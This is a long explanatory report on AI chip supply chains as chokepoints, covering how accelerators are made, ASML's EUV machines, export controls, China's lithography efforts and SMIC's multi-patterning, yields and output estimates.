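# Chipmaking equipment and AI chip supply chains as chokepoints in great-power competition

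## How AI chips are made and why some suppliers are hard to replace

The supply chain for AI chips consists of the firms, factories, machines and materials needed to turn a circuit design into a working processor in a data centre. Companies from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate its hardest steps, and China produces almost all of a few raw materials, such as the metal gallium. The US and Chinese governments have each used these positions to withhold goods from the other country. The damage this does depends on how the chips are made, because some suppliers have rivals that could replace them within months and others have none.

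The end product is an AI accelerator. This is a package that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, is a recent example from the American designer Nvidia. According to Nvidia, it has two logic dies with a total of 208 billion transistors, 288 gigabytes of HBM and a power draw of up to 1,400 watts.

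### From design to data centre

Designers begin with a set of requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that model into a physical layout. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Three firms supply most of the software: Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and the EDA arm of Germany's Siemens. The market-research firm TrendForce forecast a combined market share of 75% for them in 2025, while *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts it above 85%. The higher figure includes Ansys, a simulation-software company that Synopsys bought in 2025, which may explain part of the gap.

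The finished layout fits only one factory process. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, gives its customers a design kit with the rules of a particular process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer measures any one feature, though a smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area. The B300 uses a refinement of the 5 nm generation at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TrendForce cites reports that TSMC began volume production of the B300's successor, Rubin, at 3 nm in 2026. A designer switching foundries would have to redo much of the layout, and would lose time even if the new foundry had an equally good process and spare capacity.

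Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. Five firms make 90% of the world's wafers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper that compiles market shares along the whole chain. The market is small for such an indispensable product, with revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025 according to the industry association SEMI.

In the factory, or fab, each wafer goes through the same cycle many times. A deposition tool adds a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of a photomask, a kind of stencil for one layer, onto the resist. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and an etching tool removes the film under the gaps. Other machines implant substances that change how the silicon conducts,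 polish the surface flat and clean it. Inspection tools check for defects between steps, since an undetected flaw wastes all the later work on that part of the wafer. The early rounds build the transistors, and the later ones add the metal wiring above them.

Making an AI chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* estimates that equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new chip factory. Chipmakers print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Many of the other tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the top three American toolmakers according to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

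Fabs state their capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter the line in a given period. The number of chips that come out also depends on the size of each die and on the yield, the share of dies that work. Each B300 die is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 860 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of that size. At a yield of 80%, a wafer gives 48 good dies, enough for 24 two-die accelerators, while a yield of 40% gives only 12 accelerators for the same machine time. A chipmaker without access to the best tools may therefore still produce advanced dies, but far fewer per wafer.

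After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into dies and tests them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply the memory separately. TSMC then uses a method called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. HBM made up about two thirds of component costs for the leading American designers by the end of 2025, so a fault during packaging can destroy more value in memory than in logic.

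Server makers finally mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into racks. A liquid-cooled B300 rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. More firms and sites are involved in this step than in most earlier ones. Nvidia (2026) counts over 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for its Rubin systems, with 150 partners in Taiwan alone. Foxconn of Taiwan is the largest assembler. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 'Cutting-Edge' Vera Rubin AI Servers Are Already in Development by Foxconn* puts its share of Nvidia's next server line at about 60%, but cites only "recent estimates".

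Market shares along this chain depend on what is measured. Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Analyst estimates in Akimitsu give it 86% of the accelerator market. TSMC's 72.5% share, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), understates its position in AI chips because it covers the entire foundry business, including cheap chips on old nodes. Even on that measure, the runners-up, Samsung and China's SMIC, have only 5.9% and 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

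| Step | Leading firm and country | Recent figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, United States | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Design software | Cadence, United States | 32%, with Synopsys at 30% (2025 forecast) | TrendForce |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Japan | Top five firms together 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | Akimitsu |
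| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, United States | Top five toolmakers together 70% of all fab equipment, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Making the logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan | 72.5% of the foundry market, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, South Korea | About 57%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90%, 2025 | Akimitsu |
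| Server assembly | Foxconn, Taiwan | About 60% of Nvidia's next server line | Wccftech |

### What the chips do: training, prefill and decode

The most important of these parts for a buyer depends on whether the chips will be used for training or inference. During training, a developer uses thousands of chips for weeks to run very large amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, or weights. Inference is running the trained model to respond to users.

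*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains why the two phases of inference strain different parts of the accelerator. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt together. Each weight it fetches from memory is used in many calculations, so the speed of the logic die is usually the limit. Training resembles prefill in this respect. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one, so the limit becomes memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travels from the HBM to the logic die.

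Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, make this exact with the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the chip's peak rate of calculation, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte fetched. The two limits meet where I equals P/B. The B300 can perform 15 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and move 8 terabytes a second, so its P/B is about 1,900 operations per byte. Decode for a single user performs only four operations per byte, because each 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition. The logic die is therefore idle more than 99% of the time. If a model has 300 billion such weights and uses all of them for every token, they fill 150 gigabytes and reading them once takes about 19 milliseconds. The chip can then generate at most about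 53 tokens a second for that user, however fast its logic is.

Operators partly get around this by serving many users at once, so that each fetch of the weights produces a token for every user. By the same arithmetic, keeping the B300's logic busy would take nearly 500 simultaneous users. But each user needs a separate key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must reread at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 350 gigabytes of weights, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would reach 618 gigabytes. Newer designs need much less. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 140 gigabytes of weights, needs a cache of about 43 gigabytes for a text of the same length.

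Better logic does not remove the memory bottleneck. Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit calculation speed on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer add to the decode work. A country that can make decent logic dies but cannot get HBM would therefore struggle most to serve models to many users, and somewhat less to train them.

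### Chokepoints and bottlenecks

A step in the chain is a chokepoint when few firms supply it, buyers have no quick substitute, and a government can stop the supply. EUV lithography meets all three conditions, while server assembly arguably fails the second because many competent firms do similar work.

The second condition, that there is no quick substitute, is the hardest to judge because market shares describe present sales and reveal little about who could enter. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers an economic explanation of why entry is rare. In the tool categories that American firms lead, a Dutch or Japanese challenger would have had to spend billions of dollars on research, perhaps tens of billions, for a small and unprofitable share of the market, so capable companies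 stayed out. An export ban can make entry more attractive by removing the strongest competitor from a large market. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment alone, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are an analyst's rough forecasts, but they suggest that how quickly a supplier can be replaced depends partly on engineering and partly on which other governments join the ban.

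A cheap input can be a chokepoint. Akimitsu explains this using the standard economic result that when an input's price rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of total cost. If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price triples, the chip costs only 0.2% more, but without the material the chip cannot be made. The threat with such inputs is losing the supply, which a price index will barely show.

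A bottleneck, unlike a chokepoint, is the input that limits output at a given time, and it moves as firms invest. Epoch AI traces it from advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 to HBM later in 2025, and expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Advanced logic was a softer constraint in those two years because the four big American designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone makers for more. TSMC's logic fabs nevertheless remained a chokepoint throughout. Electricity can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint. New American power plants wait about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, which can delay a data centre longer than any chip shortage, but no foreign government can switch off that supply. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,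 and Social Transformation*, for example, Marciniak (2026) describes control over "bottlenecks" as a source of state power, where "chokepoints" would be the stricter term.

The best-known theory of that power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who in 2019 named it weaponized interdependence. They argued that traffic in global networks of finance, data and production gathers in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, gains power over everyone who depends on it. Akimitsu summarises two forms of this power. The chokepoint effect denies adversaries access to the hub, and the panopticon effect gathers information from the flows through it. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, gave Farrell and Newman examples of both. American officials searched its records for terrorist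 financing, and in 2012 Iranian banks lost access to it under European and American pressure. The panopticon effect is weaker in the chip trade, where export licence applications show governments which companies want which machines. The chip trade also has several hubs under different governments, so a state that controls one often needs the consent of those that control the others.

### How export controls work

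The main legal tool is the export licence. Under US rules, a seller must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, before it ships a controlled item. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China Current Policies and Trends* separates controls on listed technologies from controls on end uses and end users. A listed item, such as an advanced etching machine, needs a licence whichever Chinese firm has ordered it. The Entity List names foreign organisations, including Huawei, to which specified exports need a licence even if the same goods could go freely to another company. End-use rules require a licence for a sale to an unlisted firm when the goods would help it make advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule extends such requirements to goods made outside the United States if their makers used American technology or, in some cases, included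 specified American-derived parts. IAPS explains that a Japanese company that uses American machines, software or chips to make a relevant tool would need an American licence to ship it to China. The rule is very broad on paper because most of the industry relies on some American technology, but in practice it has most force over firms that depend heavily on American suppliers and customers. Japan and the Netherlands also license their toolmakers' exports under their own laws. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes that the three governments apply their controls separately, so a machine that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another.

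## Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print only the most intricate layers of an advanced chip. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most layers, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. An EUV machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150–400 million, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. No Chinese chipmaker has received one.

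### How the machine prints a layer

The machine makes its light from tin because no lamp gives off useful amounts at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Each second, a generator shoots 50,000 molten droplets, each about a third as wide as a human hair, across a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse then turns the disc into a plasma hotter than 200,000 °C, which emits EUV light in all directions. A curved mirror collects part of that light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. A laser averaging tens of kilowatts yields only a few hundred watts of usable EUV light. A flow of hydrogen is needed to keep tin from coating the mirror.

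Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a near-vacuum and is directed by mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Polished metal would not reflect enough of it, so each mirror has 40 or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, or half the wavelength of the light. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and at that spacing the weak reflections reinforce one another. A mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so the power of the source matters a great deal to engineers. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth. Zeiss, the German company that makes them, says that if a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre.

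The photomask is also a mirror, with light-absorbing material where the chip should receive no light. Its pattern is four times as large as the printed one. A narrow band of light sweeps across the mask while one stage moves the mask and another moves the wafer in sync in the opposite direction. A second wafer stage measures the next wafer during the exposure, so the light is seldom idle. Each layer must align with the one below to within about a nanometre. ASML's *Financial performance* report notes that at this accuracy a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. ASML's current main model, the NXE:3800E, exposes 220 wafers an hour, or about one every 16 seconds.

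### What the wavelength buys

The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of identical lines. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It cannot exceed 1 in air or vacuum, but a layer of water between lens and wafer bends the light and lets immersion DUV machines reach 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the illumination angle, mask design and resist quality.

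The physical minimum for k1 is 0.25. A row of lines on the mask splits light into several beams, and the optics must collect at least two of them to form an image of the lines. If the lines are too close together, the beams spread so far apart that the optics collect only one. In factories, 0.3 is a good result.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
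| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV, high-NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

The tightest wiring on a 3 nm chip has a half-pitch of roughly 12 nm. A standard EUV machine can barely print this in a single exposure, and the smallest half-pitch an immersion machine can print in one exposure is at least three times as large. Chipmakers without EUV have to build such a layer from several exposures or processing steps (multi-patterning), which takes more masks and machine time and creates more chances for defects.

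A larger aperture also has drawbacks. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the NA, so moving from 0.33 to 0.55 cuts it by a factor of 2.8, and the wafer has to be correspondingly flatter. The high-NA optics also halve the area of a single exposure to about 430 square millimetres. This is especially inconvenient for AI chips, because a die as large as those in the B300 would need two exposures stitched together.

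High-NA machines have only begun to enter production. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on them by the end of 2025, and the newest model processes 175 wafers an hour. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel was using them for certain layers of a PC processor. Intel had also qualified those layers on the standard 0.33 NA machines, so it does not yet depend on the new ones. The 0.33 NA line, which ASML introduced in 2013, is still the one that matters for AI accelerators.

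### ASML's own suppliers, and how fast it can expand

ASML says it buys about 80% of what goes into its machines from a network of 5,100 suppliers. Many parts have only one supplier because they are so specialised that paying a second company to learn to make them would rarely be worthwhile.

Zeiss's semiconductor subsidiary, Carl Zeiss SMT, is the most important of these suppliers. It makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML says that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. In 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the subsidiary. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the carbon dioxide lasers that hit the tin. The rest of the light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in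 2013 after slow progress in raising the source's power had delayed the whole EUV programme.

The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on these machines, but it depends on German optics and lasers and American light-source engineering, so Germany and the United States could each stop production. China has less leverage, which comes from the rare-earth magnets in the machines. ASML began preparing for Chinese export restrictions on these magnets in early 2024 and, as of its annual report, had seen no material effect on customers.

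This network produces few machines. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, four of them high-NA, up from 44 in 2024. Tom's Hardware puts 2025 EUV machine revenue at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per machine. ASML's backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of the year, counting system orders with written authorisation that it had not yet recorded as sales. MarketBeat, an investment site, puts the EUV part at €25.5 billion. At the 2025 average price, that is a little over 100 machines, or more than two years of deliveries at the 2025 rate.

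In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 0.33 NA machines at around 65 for the year. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. By October, the company had admitted that even the full expansion would not meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (trend.at, 2026) reports that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

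Upgrades add some EUV capacity. The NXE:3800E exposes 37% more wafers an hour than the previous model, and ASML has been bringing the newer machines already in customers' fabs up to that speed. But makers of logic dies and memory now compete for the same machines, because memory companies have been moving more of their layers to EUV. If ASML's customers keep raising their forecasts, EUV machines could join memory as a bottleneck for AI chips.

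### Why there is no second maker

Around 2000, Nikon and Canon of Japan were at least ASML's equals, and Nikon led the market. But neither belonged to the consortium that Intel and other American chipmakers had formed in 1997 to pay for EUV research at three US national laboratories, because the US government was wary of helping Japanese competitors. ASML joined in 1999 and gained access to the results. It also moved early to immersion lithography and took most of the market during the 2000s. Canon never established itself in immersion and retreated to older, cheaper kinds of machine. Nikon built an EUV prototype in the late 2000s, but it was losing the customers whose orders would have paid for the next one, and it gave up on a commercial product.

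ASML could not have funded EUV development alone without great risk. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. They were the only customers who could use EUV machines, and they had no reason to fund the same development again.

EUV machines also took more than a decade to commercialize. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), a study for the AI Futures Project, dates ASML's first EUV tools to 2006 and the first commercial chip production with them to 2019. ASML spent much of the intervening period on problems that appear only when a machine runs day and night: tin on the collector, defects on the masks, and light sources too weak to expose wafers at a profitable rate. Chipmakers had to run wafers on unfinished machines for years so that engineers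 could find these faults.

A newcomer would have to persuade one of the few chipmakers that buy these machines to go through that again. ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9% of its sales in 2025, and its top two for 38%. The newcomer would also need its own source of mirrors, because Zeiss is bound to ASML, and its own engineers, whom ASML says it can seldom hire from other industries. Meanwhile, ASML would be spending €4.7 billion a year on research across its products. Under free trade, a rational investor would stay out of this market. An export ban gives Chinese firms less reason to stay out, as it does with other tools.

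### The sale that did not happen

The ban began with an order for an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest foundry, placed in 2018. The Dutch government licensed the export. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could do so at the time only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and a Commerce Department audit found that they did not. The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, and raised the matter when the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019. Around that time the licence lapsed, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

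The Dutch government needed no new law to withhold its permission, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 states on goods with military uses, already covered lithography machines with wavelengths below 193 nm. The government has withheld it ever since. The US has meanwhile widened its own powers. The American Enterprise Institute points out that Cymer's components could bring ASML's machines under the foreign direct product rule, though it recommends using the rule only if diplomacy fails.

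Even one machine would have been valuable. A current model running at 70% of its rated speed all year would make about 1.35 million exposures. If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, that is enough for about 67,000 wafers. At 24 two-die accelerators per wafer (the figure for a B300-sized chip at 80% yield), those wafers would yield about 1.6 million accelerators. SMIC would have needed years to reach such yields, and the model it ordered was slower. Still, enforcement has to be close to perfect because each machine can support so much production. Governments can tolerate some leakage of cheaper tools, but a dozen smuggled EUV machines would undo much of the policy. Smuggling one would be very hard, however, because of its size and its dependence on ASML's engineers for installation and repair.

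Low and colleagues judge that China cannot effectively pursue nodes below 7 nm without EUV. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. Chinese firms are trying to make 5 nm chips with their older machines, at a high cost per working die.

### China's EUV programme

Reuters published the most detailed account of a Chinese machine in December 2025, reporting that a team in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers had helped build it by reverse engineering. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes around the project, and the team took parts from second-hand ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, many times the space of ASML's version. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips, and the main difficulty was getting optics of the quality that Zeiss supplies. *Chinese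 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it in August 2026 as a prototype that had produced no chips.

A second effort became public in October 2026, when Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, unveiled a light source that, like ASML's, makes EUV light with a laser and a plasma. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports an output of 15 watts and names power and long-term stability as the unsolved problems. ASML's sources reached 250 watts in 2017, when its machines could expose about 125 wafers an hour and volume production began to make sense. If speed rises in proportion to power and the mirrors are equally good, 15 watts would allow seven or eight wafers an hour. ASML's sources had similar power in the early 2010s.

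The company's other headline figure, that 90% of the components are domestic, does not show how hard the remaining 10% are to make. Besides the light source, China needs mirrors, stages, defect-free masks and suitable resists, and must make all of them work together for weeks without a breakdown.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), two South Korean professors doubt the significance of such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, an EUV specialist, suspects they are meant to tell Washington that its export restrictions are pointless and should be lifted. He adds that China announced a DUV machine some years ago, and he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results and attract more money. These are good reasons to discount publicity, but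 they apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which the Chinese government had tried to keep secret, so China's most advanced work may not be public.

Forecasts of success differ by a decade or more, partly because they refer to different events.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
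| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by Low and colleagues | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, reported by Jo | Commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| ASML's chief executive in 2024, quoted by Low and colleagues | China closes a gap of 10–15 years | 2034–2039 |
| Experts consulted by Jo | Viable machine | After 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |

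The earlier dates are compatible with the later ones because a laboratory can make a few working chips, at very high cost, long before a factory can make millions. Low and colleagues note that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. They take ASML's history as a base rate and then adjust it. If the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 corresponds to ASML's first tools of 2006, the same 13-year period would end in 2038.

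The main disagreement is over how far to adjust that date. China knows which design works, while ASML had to find out. It can also hire people who have built the machine before, and the state will pay for failures that would bankrupt a company. But ASML had help from Zeiss and Trumpf, and from chipmakers in several countries that tested its machines in leading fabs, while China has to create most of its suppliers at the same time as the machine. If China's advantages halved ASML's 13 years, commercial production would begin around 2031 or 2032, which would be remarkably fast but not absurd for a project with this much support. The late 2030s remain the better guess for large volumes, because the only publicly reported light source is still at 15 watts and no Chinese EUV machine is known to have made a chip.

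### Other ways to print fine patterns

Canon re-entered the competition in October 2023 with a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and then lifts the template off. The pattern does not pass through projection optics, so the Rayleigh formula does not limit its resolution. Canon says the machine prints lines 14 nm wide, which is fine enough for a 5 nm chip. It delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Because the template touches the wafer, a speck of dust can damage both, and aligning one layer with the next is harder than with projected light. The method suits memory chips better than large logic dies because memory chips contain spare cells to replace faulty ones.

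The American start-up Substrate wants to use X-rays from a particle accelerator for lithography. These have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. In October 2025 it published images of printed features about 12 nm across. Such images demonstrate resolution, but not whether the company can align dozens of layers or make working chips at a competitive speed.

Accelerators could also produce ordinary EUV light. xLight, another American company, plans to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser, in which a fast beam of electrons emits light as it passes through a row of magnets. The US Commerce Department offered the company up to $150 million in December 2025. If the laser works, it would make ASML's machines more powerful, but they would still need ASML's stages and Zeiss's mirrors. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing favour a storage ring, in which electrons circulate in very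 tight bunches and emit much stronger light than they would if spread out. They and German colleagues demonstrated the bunching at a ring in Berlin and published the result in *Nature* in 2021. The experiment used an infrared laser and followed the electrons for a single turn, while a factory would need continuous light at 13.5 nm.

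## Older lithography machines and China's advanced chips

The Chinese foundry SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022 without owning an EUV machine. It prints them with immersion DUV machines, which ASML is still allowed to ship to many Chinese factories. According to Bloomberg figures in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), one costs nearly $90 million, less than half the price of an advanced EUV model. Nikon, the only other established supplier, had 1.3% of the market in 2024, according to an estimate that Low and colleagues cite. Supply is therefore nearly as concentrated as it is for EUV machines, but China already owns many of these DUV machines. Analysts disagree about how many AI chips they can make and how long they would last without ASML's help.

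### Printing finer lines than one exposure allows

A single immersion exposure can print lines at a pitch (the distance between the centers of neighboring lines) as small as about 80 nm. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which also didn't use EUV, had a pitch of 40 nm for its tightest wires and 30 nm for its fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors.

With double exposure, engineers split such a pattern between two masks. The first mask prints every other line at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching tool cuts those lines into a hard film below. Engineers then apply a fresh coat of resist, and the second mask prints the remaining lines halfway between the first ones, which reduces the pitch to 40 nm. They can place the lines even closer together by using three or four masks.

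The main weakness of this method is alignment. Suppose the lines and gaps should each be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps will alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and wires that are too close may touch or interfere with each other's signals. The machine usually aligns both exposures to marks in an earlier layer, so their errors combine. If each error is typically 2 nm and they are independent, the typical error between the exposures is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm. With four masks the gaps shrink to 10 nm, and the same error is more than a quarter of the gap's width.

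Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of this error because it needs only one exposure for the lines:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers them with an even film, including their side walls.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all the flat surfaces, so that only the upright strips on the side walls remain.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines. Each has left two strips behind, and the strips have a pitch of 40 nm.

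Self-aligned quadruple patterning uses these strips as the temporary lines for a second round, which brings the pitch to 20 nm. The thickness of the film now sets the spacing, and deposition tools can control that to a fraction of a nanometre. But if a temporary line is 2 nm too wide, the gap it leaves is also 2 nm too wide and the gaps on either side are too narrow. The method also produces only long parallel lines, joined in loops at their ends. To turn them into a circuit, the chipmaker needs further masks to cut the lines in chosen places. Each cut has to hit one line and miss its neighbours, so alignment matters again.

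A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. The Institute estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. If each of 100 extra steps leaves 99.9% of the dies intact, together they still ruin almost 10%. The extra steps also keep each wafer in the factory longer, so engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change has worked.

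### SMIC's processes and output

SMIC does not publish a roadmap for its advanced nodes, so outsiders learn about them mainly by cutting chips open. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. The teardown showed that SMIC made the chip with its N+3 process, a denser version of its 7 nm technology that falls just short of a 5 nm process.

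Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to it only in late 2028. It also expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead in density through 2030, because TSMC is also moving to finer nodes.

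The public figures for SMIC's yield and cost are weak. The American Enterprise Institute writes that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, but its source is a March 2025 news item about a process SMIC had not finished. A Korean report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* forecast a yield of around 30% and a price about 50% above TSMC's. Both sets of figures are forecasts from unnamed industry sources. If the price is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, they imply that a working die from SMIC would cost four to six times as much as one from TSMC, mostly because of SMIC's lower yield.

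Estimates of China's monthly output of advanced-chip wafers differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave what it called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Five months later, sources told Nikkei that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). All About Industries adds that most of these wafers are SMIC's 7 nm production. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output, since a new line can run well below capacity while engineers raise its yield. Even so, one of the two estimates is probably far off.

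Nikkei's sources also described a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. According to the industry site AnySilicon, SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was the equivalent of 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month. That equals about 490,000 of the 12-inch (300 mm) wafers used for advanced chips. To meet the 2030 goal, China would have to add more advanced capacity than SMIC now has for all types of chips.

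### Why large dies suffer most

A simple model shows how strongly die size affects these numbers. If defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A will have A × D defects on average. The chance that it has none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimetres each. SMIC's defect density is not public, so the table uses three illustrative values. It also includes a 100-square-millimetre die, roughly the size of a phone processor.

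| Defects per cm² | Yield at 100 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Yield at 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 4% |

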